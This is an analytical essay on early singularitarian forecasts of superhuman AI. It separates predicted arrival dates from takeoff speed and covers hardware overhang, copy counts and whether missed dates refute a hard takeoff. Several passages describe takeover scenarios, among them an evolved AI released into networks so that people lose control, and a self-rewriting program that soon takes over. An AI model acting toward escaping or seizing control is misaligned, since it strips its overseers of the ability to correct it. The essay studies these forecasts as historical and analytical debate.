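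Despite the label, Clemmensen and his wife were still saving to retire in about 2015 and to send their daughter to college in 2008. He explained that his projection might be wrong, and that if it was right, money would be meaningless anyway.

Yudkowsky did not want to be labelled with a single year. He described his estimate as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that world events continued more or less as usual and that there was a Singularity Institute. The next day he wrote that without an organised drive for the Singularity, he would move the end of his range to 2025. He called a projection of 2050 "absurd". He thought that if the Singularity had not happened by then, a nuclear war or a revolt against machines would have destroyed the technology.

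The curve gives more information than a single year, but it still covers only the arrival date. A one-hour takeoff and a five-year takeoff would fall at the same point on it if both produced superintelligence in 2009.

Some members treated a person's predicted date as a clue to his motives. Eugene Leitl joked that people who chose 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by "escaping into the home for the elderly", and Yudkowsky agreed that some people couldn't bear public embarrassment. Steve Nichols suspected that the Singularity was a "moveable feast" that gave believers a way out when it failed to happen. Clemmensen replied that earlier prophecies depended on faith, while singularitarian projections were consistent with trend lines.

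That was a poor defence of his own date of 2006, which he had reached in 1996 by allowing ten years. In January 2002 he offered another defence, saying that as far as he could tell, everybody else who had changed a prediction had chosen an earlier date, so the predictions were moving closer to his. Yudkowsky had certainly chosen an earlier date, but if he moved it by seventeen years because of one untested argument about the brain, his coming closer to 2006 adds little support for that year.

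### "A hard take-off Singularity in 2006"

Earlier that month, Rafal Smigrodzki had written about which risks would matter "if the Singularity comes as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky answered that the only person he knew of who predicted this was Clemmensen. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, replied that he had thought it was Yudkowsky "who predicted a hard take-off Singularity in 2006". He had since concluded from the archives that in January 2001 Yudkowsky put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025. He had apparently misread the revision as a range, since 2025 was the date Yudkowsky had just given up.

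Yudkowsky didn't recall the prediction. He said his current range was 2005 to 2020, and more likely 2008 to 2015. He made no comment on "hard take-off", which both he and Clemmensen did expect, though the date in Smigrodzki's phrase was only Clemmensen's. Someone who remembered both men as believers in a hard takeoff could easily attribute one man's date to the other.

At about the same time, list members also discussed takeoff speed without giving dates. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, looked for alternatives to the hard-takeoff model and wondered whether anyone could write equations for them. He suggested that the growth equation might contain a term that had always been zero at historical rates of progress, so nobody would know about it yet. His example was an AI that turned against the development of AI, as some people turn against the advance of knowledge, but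 with far more power to stop it. The result might be a soft takeoff, or "a series of failed Spikelets before The Spike".

This possibility is coherent and would work the same way in 2010 or 2051, but Jones gave no reason to think such an AI would appear or succeed. In April 2002 he recalled that people at Extro 5, an Extropian conference, had compared soft and hard models. In the hardest model he knew of, the AI writes all the necessary software itself in the last few minutes.

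### Eder's seven years

In January 2003, in an SL4 discussion about when to expect "TEOTWAWKI" (the end of the world as we know it), Dani Eder offered a date based on economics. Like nde_plume, he looked for when computing power becomes cheaper than brain power for design work. He measured computing power in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second.

Eder put the brain's computing power at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops. He estimated that a computer doing the work of one design engineer around the clock would be worth about $3 million. Dividing that value by the computing power gives the price at which computers become competitive, between $30,000 and $30 per teraflop. He thought prices would reach these thresholds in 5 to 20 years, and added seven years "to allow time to usefully deploy the computers", which put the Singularity between 2015 and 2030.

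The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, and Eder allowed 15 years for prices to fall that far, which means they halve every eighteen months. The width of his range therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. A comparison with nde_plume's calculation shows how much depends on the estimate for the brain.

| | nde_plume, 2001 | Eder, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to replace one engineer | 0.25 teraflops | 100 to 100,000 teraflops |
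| Value of that computing power | $240,000 (three years' pay) | $3 million |
| Competitive price per teraflop | $960,000 | $30,000 to $30 |
| Year when computers become cheaper | Already reached | 2008 to 2023 |
| Date of the Singularity | Unpredictable | 2015 to 2030 |

Eder's seven years begin when computers become cheap enough, whether or not anyone has written human-level software, and end at the Singularity. If the software is ready at the start, the takeoff lasts the full seven years. If it arrives a month before the end, the takeoff lasts a month. If human-level AI exists earlier, on machines that cost more than the engineers they replace, the takeoff lasts longer than seven years. The Singularity's date is the same in all three cases, so Eder's estimate provides no information about the takeoff's speed.

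Michael LaTorra replied to Eder that the inputs were too uncertain to help much with the date. He also suggested that the next generation of machines might become productive sooner than personal computers had. He cited as an indicator a *Scientific American* article about software that evolved electronic circuits on a thousand Pentium chips and had reproduced 15 patented inventions. If deployment took two years instead of seven, Eder's range would become 2010 to 2025, but the length of the takeoff would still be unknown.

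### Goertzel and Hibbard on SL4

Participants in these exchanges separated date from speed most clearly when they argued about regulation. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that the Singularity Institute was wrong to neglect politics, because only government regulation could make powerful organisations build AI that served everyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about takeoff speed. He divided the participants into people who thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, after a radical insight into AI design, and people who expected a soft takeoff, in which "true AI is approached gradually". He thought regulation and careful peer review might be relevant in a soft takeoff. His own projection was "a semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

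Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because no current research was making real progress on connecting words to experience. He argued that a program can't reason intelligently about horses unless it links the word to the sight, sound and feel of horses, and that solving this problem would require much faster computers. He expected the singularity to come years or even decades after those machines, because difficult technical problems would probably remain and a superintelligent mind would need a great deal of experience to mature, as people do.

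Both reasons were open to challenge. For instance, copies of one AI could share their experience, which human children can't do. But solving the first problem would bring the arrival date forward without necessarily shortening the takeoff, as Hibbard's forecast illustrates.

His wording was less clear, because he twice said that Goertzel's question about "timing" was relevant to regulation but meant something different each time. He first meant speed, and asked whether the public and the government would be able to react before the singularity was over. He later meant the arrival date, and argued that regulation wasn't needed yet because real machine intelligence was decades away. Hanson had used the same word for both questions in 1998.

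Goertzel's division also differed slightly from the usual one, because a gradual approach to "true AI" describes the years before human-level AI. Progress could be gradual before that point and sudden afterwards. Goertzel described this possibility in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried in 2010. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and that the path to that level would be "somewhat gradual". He thought a hard takeoff was possible after that, but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He may have meant this sequence when he earlier wrote "semi-hard", or he may have meant a takeoff of medium length.

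### Did Goertzel expect an early date and a takeoff of some years?

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, came close to deriving a date from a speed. He defined a "Transcension" as a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, which could occur however slowly technology advanced, and a Singularity as a Transcension brought about by accelerating technology. He thought a Singularity was extremely likely, and wrote that if the idea is correct, "then the Singularity is near", whereas a Transcension might be 10,000 years away.

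Acceleration alone doesn't imply that the Singularity is near. A process can speed up throughout and still take a long time to finish, and estimating how long requires a starting level and a growth rate. Goertzel was also writing about technology in general, and he treated the takeoff of a single AI as a separate claim. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that such a takeoff would take hours or minutes, and considered that view more extreme than what most believers in the Singularity thought.

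The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on that year's Singularity Summit, noted that Goertzel had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said that he had seven years left. Both statements point to 2016, but the ten years had applied only if people really tried. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, where he extrapolated from trends, Goertzel wrote that curves of technological progress suggest a much later Singularity, around 2040 to 2060.

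He eventually combined an early date with a takeoff lasting a few years. IFLScience's *Top computer scientist thinks super intelligent AI could be here by 2029* quotes him as saying that radically superhuman AI could follow human-level AI "within a few years". That counts as a soft takeoff under LessWrong's definition. But he said it long after the SL4 discussion, where he had called his view "semi-hard" without giving a date or a duration.

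### How common was the confusion?

People in these exchanges rarely treated date and speed as the same thing. Smigrodzki combined them in one label and applied it to the wrong person, and Jones offered terms for speed when he wanted terms for dates. Only Goertzel, in his remark about nearness, inferred a date from a rate of change. Nde_plume and Hibbard gave separate arguments for date and speed.

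Forecasters much more often gave a date without a speed, as Clemmensen, Eder and Yudkowsky all did. The omission doesn't prove that they confused the two or that they distinguished them. When Clemmensen wrote "2006", he may still have been imagining the takeoff of a few hours from his 1996 essay, and readers who knew the essay would have imagined it too.

These are only a few threads, with fewer than twenty participants, from two lists that ran for years. Most of them began with a question about dates, so they probably overrepresent discussions of dates that didn't mention speed. They can't show how common the confusion was on either list.

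## The 2010 argument that a later arrival would be more sudden

Nde_plume and Hibbard gave separate arguments for the date and the speed. In October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University told a philosophy conference in Munich that the date helps to determine the speed. They argued that the takeoff will probably start slowly if human-level AI comes early, and will probably be sharp if it comes late, because more spare computing power will exist by the time somebody gets the software right.

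### Leitl's idle computers

Sandberg had argued about a version of this idea nine years earlier on the Extropians list. On May 1, 2001, Leitl wrote that hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to design software for it, so more and more of its capacity was going to waste. He expected the gap to widen with molecular electronics and fast optical networks "running buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code". He predicted that somebody would then find an evolutionary method that used the hardware far better, breed an AI with it and release it into the network, perhaps by accident, and that people would very soon lose control.

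Sandberg accepted that the gap existed but asked why software should improve in one sudden jump. He argued that programmers wasted hardware because buying more was cheaper than writing better code. If Moore's Law slowed for a while, they would have a strong economic reason to catch up, and the gap could close gradually. Leitl conceded that there would be no explosion if unorthodox methods started to work well first, because everyone would rush to adopt them. But he replied that the gap had lasted four or five decades, and he was extrapolating it for only two or three more.

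The next day, Sandberg added that he had seen no evidence that a lot of computing power would produce smarter behaviour without better algorithms. Leitl agreed that raw power was useless from the wrong starting point, and guessed that the barrier "might take several decades of hard work to pierce". He therefore expected AI to arrive late and suddenly. He didn't say that the delay would make its arrival more sudden, but this follows from his premise, since the idle capacity grows every year.

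### From cheap hardware to software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument that they attributed to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge:

1. Within several decades, computers more powerful than a human brain will be cheap.
2. Once they are cheap, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Therefore, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

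Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gave a looser version that ends with an intelligence explosion. In his example, cheap human-level processors arrive by 2040, human-level AI follows within another 30 years, and the explosion occurs by 2070.

He thought the hardware forecast was "pretty plausible". He found the explosion moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution had not optimised humans for AI research. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, as Chislenko had with his very fast insects. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec had supported that step by observing that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

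Shulman and Sandberg found that the connection between hardware and performance was weak in many fields. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

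This suggested to them that AI research was short of ideas. They blamed serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. Nobody can design the next experiment until the last one has produced results, and 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working on it for ten. If that is right, human-level AI may arrive long after the hardware for it does.

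### What the first AI finds waiting

Suppose first that hardware is the limit. Researchers know roughly what to build, so they build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. The AI takes up most of that computer, leaving little room for extra copies. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the first powerful AI in this situation as very expensive and therefore rare. Its owners have to wait for more hardware to get more work out of it, so the intelligence explosion at first grows "just" as fast as Moore's Law.

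If software is the limit, computers become powerful enough and keep improving while researchers are stuck. When the software works, its owners can run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version. This hardware overhang makes a sudden takeoff possible.

The size of the overhang is easy to calculate. Call the year when the leading project could first afford to run one human-level AI "hardware parity". If affordable computing power doubles every T years and the software arrives L years after parity, then:

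Copies at the start = 2^(L/T)

With a doubling time of two years and a delay of 20 years, the project can run 2^10 copies, or about 1,000.

Converting copies into a length of takeoff requires another assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that getting from human level to superintelligence takes W = 10,000 years of work by one human-level AI, that copies can divide this work perfectly, and that hardware keeps doubling on schedule. The takeoff then lasts:

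D = T × log₂(1 + W ln 2 / (T × 2^(L/T)))

| Software arrives | Copies at the start | Takeoff lasts | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At parity | 1 | 23.5 years | 23.5 years after parity |
| 10 years later | 32 | 13.5 years | 23.5 years after parity |
| 20 years later | 1,024 | 4.3 years | 24.3 years after parity |
| 30 years later | 32,768 | 3.5 months | 30.3 years after parity |
| 40 years later | About 1 million | 3.5 days | 40 years after parity |

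In the last column, a ten-year delay in human-level AI postpones superintelligence by only about nine days, because the few AIs that could have run during those ten years would have done less than 1% of the work. A forecaster could therefore predict the date of superintelligence correctly and still be wrong by ten years about the length of the takeoff.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, soft singularity, while pessimists, who think software is the hard part, should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for one that was late but smooth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same idea. It calls the ratio of available to required computing power "physical headroom", and in its model the takeoff takes longer when this ratio is low.

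### Soon and sudden again

Clemmensen and the young Yudkowsky had expected superintelligence to arrive both soon and suddenly, a combination that looks wrong by this argument. By 2010 the Singularity Institute no longer gave a date. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute didn't know exactly when the explosion would happen, and that AI was probably "primarily a software problem that will require new insight".

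But Clemmensen's forecast was consistent, because "early" and "late" in this argument are relative to hardware parity, not the calendar. He believed the world already had enough hardware in 1996. If so, an AI that appeared in 2006 would have been at least ten years late.

Human-level AI needs both hardware and software, so it arrives when the later of the two is ready. The example below uses invented dates and again assumes that computing power doubles every two years.

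| Hardware is sufficient | Software is ready | Human-level AI arrives | Copies at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2040 | 2040 | About 1,000 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 2020 | About 1,000 |
| 2040 | 2020 | 2040 | 1 |

The later AI has the more sudden takeoff in the first two rows, where only the software date changes, but the earlier AI does in the last two, where only the hardware date changes. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion holds when people are fairly sure how much computing power human-level AI needs but unsure when they will have the software.

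In the 1990s people were very unsure about both. At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, the highest and lowest estimates of when hardware would match the brain were 35 years apart. Singularitarians tended to choose low estimates of the brain's power. A low estimate makes AI possible sooner and leaves more spare hardware when it arrives, which is how predictions of an early arrival came to be linked with predictions of a sudden one.

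A late but smooth singularity is also coherent if human-level AI needs an enormous computer even when its software is efficient. If the first program is merely wasteful, it can free most of its hardware by rewriting itself, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 example of an AI that needed a hundred times the brain's computing power.

Sandberg's own question to Leitl in 2001 also applies here. A sharp takeoff requires the last improvement in the software to be large. If the software improves gradually instead, programs slightly below human level will appear first, and people will run them on the spare machines. The world will then get some of the benefit of the overhang, and some warning, before human-level AI exists.

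### A thousand copies are not a thousand times faster

Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting a late arrival weakens their reason for expecting a sharp takeoff. If 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, then 1,000 copies of an AI probably can't do in one day what a single copy does in 1,000 days. The serial bottlenecks that delay human researchers for decades may also delay the copies.

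Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this problem as the "stepping on toes effect", the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. A contributor to the 2025 discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* roughly estimated that the labour going into frontier AI research had grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 over 13 years, but that the effective increase was perhaps a factor of 100 after allowing for the difficulty of working in parallel.

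Those guesses imply that research speed grows as the number of researchers raised to a power between one half and two thirds. A thousand copies would then speed up research by a factor of between 32 and 100. At the lower figure, a thousandfold speedup would require the software to be 40 years late instead of 20. Copies of one AI might do better than people, since they start with the same knowledge and don't need to be hired or taught, but nobody had measured this for a takeoff.

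*The Intelligence Explosion*, by Salamon and Bostrom, cited the 2010 paper for a different use of the spare hardware: running AIs at far more than human speed. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster doesn't have to divide its work among a hundred colleagues. This is a good reply where thinking is the bottleneck, but it is less useful where the AI has to wait for an experiment. It also requires hardware that can speed up a single mind. Since clock speeds stalled in the 2000s, most of the growth in computing power has come from adding processors that work in parallel, which help a single mind only as far as its thinking can be split among them.

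Sandberg recognized that hardware was only one possible limit. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reproduces his list of seven things that might restrict how fast intelligence can amplify itself: "Hardware demands vs. available hardware," economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, bandwidth and the speed of light. An overhang removes the hardware limit and reduces the need for investment, but leaves most of the others in place.

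### An early AI might improve its own software

An early arrival leads to a soft takeoff only if the AI has to wait for hardware, and it could instead rewrite its software to need less. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power but is clever enough to discover better algorithms and chips. In their scenario, there are soon a thousand AIs, each smarter than a human and thinking thousands of times faster.

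They point out that a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. A 100-megawatt data centre, for instance, uses as much as a million people at 100 watts each. This suggests that AI could become much more efficient, though it doesn't show how quickly anyone could find the improvements.

Chess provides a measurement of the gain from better software. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern version of the program Stockfish can play at the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994, and better algorithms had about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computing power. If a human-level AI improved its own software by that much, it could run 100 copies of itself on a computer that previously ran one. Hardware improvements alone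 would take 13 years to make that possible.

Human programmers took many years to make those improvements in chess. An AI might be faster, partly because it can use each one immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contrasts such software improvements with hardware improvements, which typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. So an early takeoff could be sudden even without any overhang at the start.

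The AI would still need computing power to test its ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that a software-only explosion is plausible only if extra research labour can readily substitute for computing power. This matters more for an early AI, which fills its owners' largest computer and leaves little room for experiments, than for a late one, which would have plenty of room. If experiments are important, some of the link between date and speed therefore remains despite the objection.

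### Training takes more computing power than running

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would be about as big as its owners could afford to run. Modern AI companies face a different limit, because training a language model on an enormous amount of text takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares note that if training is the bottleneck, a large amount of hardware becomes available to run fast-thinking AIs when training ends.

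A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model a company could run on the computers that trained it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it produces. Producing a token therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on one, whatever the model's size. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same computers could produce three times as many tokens, or 45 trillion. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, produces about 86 million in that time, so the company could run about 520,000 copies at once.

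This figure is too high for a practical system, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. If they lose nine tenths of their efficiency, the company can run 52,000 copies. If the model also writes a hundred tokens of working for every useful one, the company has the equivalent of 520 copies working at full speed, which still leaves considerable room for extra copies.

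So even an AI that arrives as early as its hardware allows can have an overhang. With 50,000 copies at the start, the 10,000 years of work in the earlier example take about ten weeks instead of 23.5 years. A further delay of 20 years would cut this to under two hours if 50 million copies could divide the work perfectly, but they clearly could not. Well before there were that many copies, the slowest chain of experiments would determine how long the takeoff lasted, and adding more copies would hardly shorten it.

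This is the most serious objection to the link today. Extra hardware still won't slow a takeoff down, so the direction of the link holds, but the difference between early and late takeoffs becomes much smaller. Shulman and Sandberg expected an early AI to have little computing power left for extra copies. If it could instead start with 50,000 copies, and a late one with 50 million, the two takeoffs could be almost equally sudden.

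### Whether to hurry

Sandberg thought that a late, sharp singularity would be dangerous. Society would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever was first would gain so much that projects would be tempted to neglect safety. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's Law, but asked who would want to. He also suggested accelerating brain emulation, because he thought it depended more on hardware and so might arrive before a large hardware overhang built up. If the neuroscience proved to be the hard part, emulations would have an overhang too.

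In 2023 Altman used the same link to support short timelines, adding that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that Altman then undermined this excuse by rushing to build far more computing hardware. They have a point, because the argument favours getting the software early, while hardware is scarce. Building more chips reduces that scarcity and leaves more hardware available to any AI that arrives later.

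*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang. It would if factories kept producing better chips during the moratorium. Suppose a ten-year moratorium covers only training, and computing power doubles every two years. The first project to resume then has 32 times as much computing power to work with. If the moratorium also stops the growth of computing power, the project has the same amount as before, and the delay has no effect on takeoff speed through hardware. Whether a ten-year delay makes takeoff sharper therefore depends on what caused the delay and how computing power changed during it.

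## When missed dates are taken to refute a sudden takeoff

Shulman and Sandberg argued that a delay would make the takeoff more sudden. Delay can also seem to support the opposite conclusion, that a runaway may never happen, because the years singularitarians named passed without a Singularity. Most people who bring up the missed dates criticize the dates, or the judgement of the people who gave them, but not the claims about takeoff speed.

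### Kelly's list of dates

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, who has also argued that experiments would slow a takeoff, collected all the predicted dates for the Singularity that he could find. He published the result, *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog, The Technium.

The idea came from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, and they expected the first superhuman AI to supply the technology at once. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates people had predicted for this with the years in which they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, recalled that the years matched in every case. Maes hadn't kept her data, so Kelly and a researcher gathered a new set. In half of their cases, the forecaster expected the Singularity within his lifetime, if he lived to 100. Kelly proposed a law that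 favourable predictions about technology mostly fall within the predictor's lifetime.

Only half of the cases fit, even assuming such a generous lifespan, which is weak support for a law about most predictions. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts tested the idea on a larger set of forecasts of human-level AI. If everyone chose a date just before their own death, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation between age and wait would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero.

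Kelly accused forecasters of wishful thinking about dates. He reported their belief that a superhuman AI would deliver immortality immediately, but he didn't dispute it there. Even if fear of death led someone to forecast 2040 instead of 2080, a takeoff that began in 2080 could still last only a week.

Readers on LessWrong found mistakes in Kelly's list. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability across the twenty-first century and beyond. It gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, which one reader pointed out was the low end of his range of 2005 to 2020. Others found old statements in which Yudkowsky said he had widened his real guess at both ends to get that range. He had also called 2005 a "target date" that he might meet with a hundred million dollars a year. Kelly had therefore treated either the edge of a range or a target as a prediction. Anyone who relied on the list would have counted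 Yudkowsky as wrong at the end of 2005, when his range had fifteen years left.

### A critic who did draw the inference

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor who had been arguing against runaway self-improvement wrote that people had expected the Singularity in 2000, then in 2005, then in 2010. No believer, the critic complained, had ever thought "maybe that's evidence our theory isn't actually right after all". The critic compared believers to people who wait on a hilltop for flying saucers and, when none arrive, announce a new date. The theory was recursive self-improvement, so the critic was clearly using the missed dates as evidence against a sudden takeoff.

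Someone asked who had predicted 2000 or 2005. The critic could name only Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that machines would do well at his conversation test in about fifty years. Turing's forecast was about human-level conversation and did not include a takeoff. Another participant offered Kelly's list but noted that its references were poor.

One defender replied that a receding date is only a possible warning sign. An atom of promethium-145, for example, has an average of about 25 years left before it decays, however long it has already lasted. Somebody answered that physicists expect this of promethium, but would worry if they had predicted a fixed decay time and kept postponing it. The objection is fair where dates are concerned, since a long wait can count against a theory that predicts a short one. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, one with an average wait of 10 years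 and the other with an average wait of 100. After 20 years without the event, the 10-year theory has a 14% chance of being right. But a late takeoff can still be sudden, just as an atom that lasts eighty years decays as abruptly as one that lasts a day.

Another defender argued that if most takeoffs would kill everyone, survivors will always see missed dates, because a world where takeoff happened in 2005 would have nobody left in 2010 to notice. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. If it were sound in general, someone who had survived ten rounds of Russian roulette would have no reason to suspect that the gun was empty. Anyone could also use it to excuse any forecast of extinction, whatever its date or speed.

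The critic had a much better argument that did not depend on dates. Each doubling of resources seems to bring the same gain in capability. A chess program, for example, gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. On this view, a self-improving program would need ever larger inputs to keep improving. The critic offered to give up this theory if anyone demonstrated sustained self-improvement beyond that curve, and complained that the other side would name no comparable test short of the apocalypse. Such a demonstration would be direct evidence about speed, whenever it occurred.

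### Garfinkel's record of forecasts

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made a more careful case twelve years later, when Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. As evidence, he collected forecasts of Yudkowsky's that he considered dramatic and overconfident. He called the collection cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky.

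Garfinkel treated the arrival date and the takeoff as separate questions. Yudkowsky had believed that a small team of his own had a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010, and Garfinkel listed this belief among the "fairly clearcut" failures. He concluded from it that Yudkowsky's short timelines had proved wrong, that the route to AI Yudkowsky had been very confident about had seemingly proved wrong too, and that Yudkowsky might overrate his own insights. His evidence included the documentation for Flare, the programming language from the 2000 plan, which promised to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

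He put the sudden takeoff in a different group, "predictions that we don't yet know are wrong", though he thought it would very likely turn out false. As he understood the prediction, AI would have very little effect on the world until a small team with little computing power had a key insight and wrote a program that would rewrite itself and soon take over. His evidence against it was that AI progress since then had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

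A period of years in which AI is useful but not yet superintelligent is evidence against a jump from almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about whether progress will be sudden after AI reaches human level, because the hardware built to train an AI can also run many copies of it.

Garfinkel also thought the original reasons were too weak to support such an extreme prediction. One of those reasons was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. He replied that a human-level system might need fewer than 10 million lines of code but still have to wait for computing power. That objection, like the critic's curve, would have been just as good in 1996.

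### An archive entry

Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026, goes further than Garfinkel. Its preface describes a catalogue of predictions "that the calendar has since refuted", along with some that are still open, and disclaims both ridicule and vindication. The entry for Yudkowsky lists a 2001 forecast that predicted arrival in 2010 and gives its status as "Closed".

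The explanation is that no seed AI had gone "critical" by 2010 or by 2020, and that "the recursive-self-improvement pathway he described was not realised". Both statements are true of those years, but they refute only the predicted date. Nobody has yet tried the pathway, so it may be impossible, or it may still work once someone builds a seed AI. The compilers put both statements under the heading "Why it is considered incorrect", which treats the missed dates as evidence against the mechanism too, though they didn't write that a sudden takeoff is impossible.

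The entry's wording makes this inference easier. It quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a seed AI "going critical" between 2005 and 2020, and gives Garfinkel's post as its source. But the post quotes him as saying that the AI would "reach transhumanity" in those years. "Going critical" suggests a chain reaction, so it adds a claim about speed to a prediction that only gave a date. The archive also credits Yudkowsky with publicly citing this kind of prediction as an error. But Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work for neglecting the danger of AI and, as far as Garfinkel knew, had never dealt with the failed forecasts.

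### What a missed date can test

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) divided predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios and plans, with a fourth group for general problems and statements about the whole field. A timeline gives a date for a milestone, such as Turing's. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs. A plan is a conditional claim about what somebody does, such as that people can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.

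The singularitarians made predictions of every type, often on the same page.

| Type | A singularitarian example | What the lack of any such AI by 2010 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A superintelligence will emerge before May 2006 | The prediction was false |
| Scenario | If an AI can redesign itself, it will quickly pass human level | Nothing directly, because no AI met the condition |
| Plan | If a small group follows this design, it will produce a seed AI | Something, to the extent that a group followed the design |
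| General statement | AI is mainly a software problem | Very little |

A hard takeoff is a scenario about how fast AI would improve once takeoff begins, so a missed arrival date doesn't refute it. Similarly, the claim "if a spark reaches the petrol, it will all burn at once" is false only if a spark arrives and the petrol burns slowly or not at all. Ten years without a spark may discredit a prediction that one would arrive by then, but it doesn't show how flammable the petrol is.

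Armstrong and colleagues also suggested testing a prediction for hidden assumptions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the prediction would still hold. If somebody had given Yudkowsky his hundred million dollars a year, or if chip-making had stalled in 1990, any sensible arrival date would have to change. His argument that an AI able to improve its own design would keep improving would not need revising in either case, because it includes no claim about how the AI came to exist.

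### A probability example

A missed date can still be indirect evidence about speed. Suppose someone in 2000 thinks a sudden and a gradual takeoff are equally likely, and then nothing arrives by the predicted date. That person's updated beliefs should depend on how likely an arrival by that date was under each view.

We can imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 500 with a sudden takeoff and 500 with a gradual one. The missed date rules out every world in which AI had arrived by then.

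| Chance of arrival by the date, if sudden | Chance of arrival by the date, if gradual | Sudden worlds left | Gradual worlds left | Chance of sudden now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

As a formula:

Odds of sudden after the miss = odds before × P(nothing yet | sudden) / P(nothing yet | gradual)

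If arrival by the forecast date was equally likely with a sudden or a gradual takeoff, a miss rules out the same share of sudden and gradual cases, and the chance of a sudden takeoff stays at 50%. This holds however confident the forecast was. Even if arrival by the date had been 99% likely in both cases, a miss would badly undermine the date forecast without being evidence about takeoff speed.

The fall to 20% comes from how that row divides the 1,000 worlds among the four combinations of date and speed. It starts with 400 soon and sudden, 100 late and sudden, 100 soon and gradual, and 400 late and gradual. The missed date rules out the soon worlds, so 100 of the remaining 500 are sudden. Someone would start with those numbers only if their main reason for expecting a sudden takeoff was also a reason to expect an early one. Someone persuaded by Shulman and Sandberg would start closer to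 the reverse, with most sudden worlds late and most gradual worlds soon, and the same miss should make them more confident of a sudden takeoff.

The last row is closer to how most people outside these groups saw the early dates. They thought those dates were unlikely under any theory, so they have little to revise.

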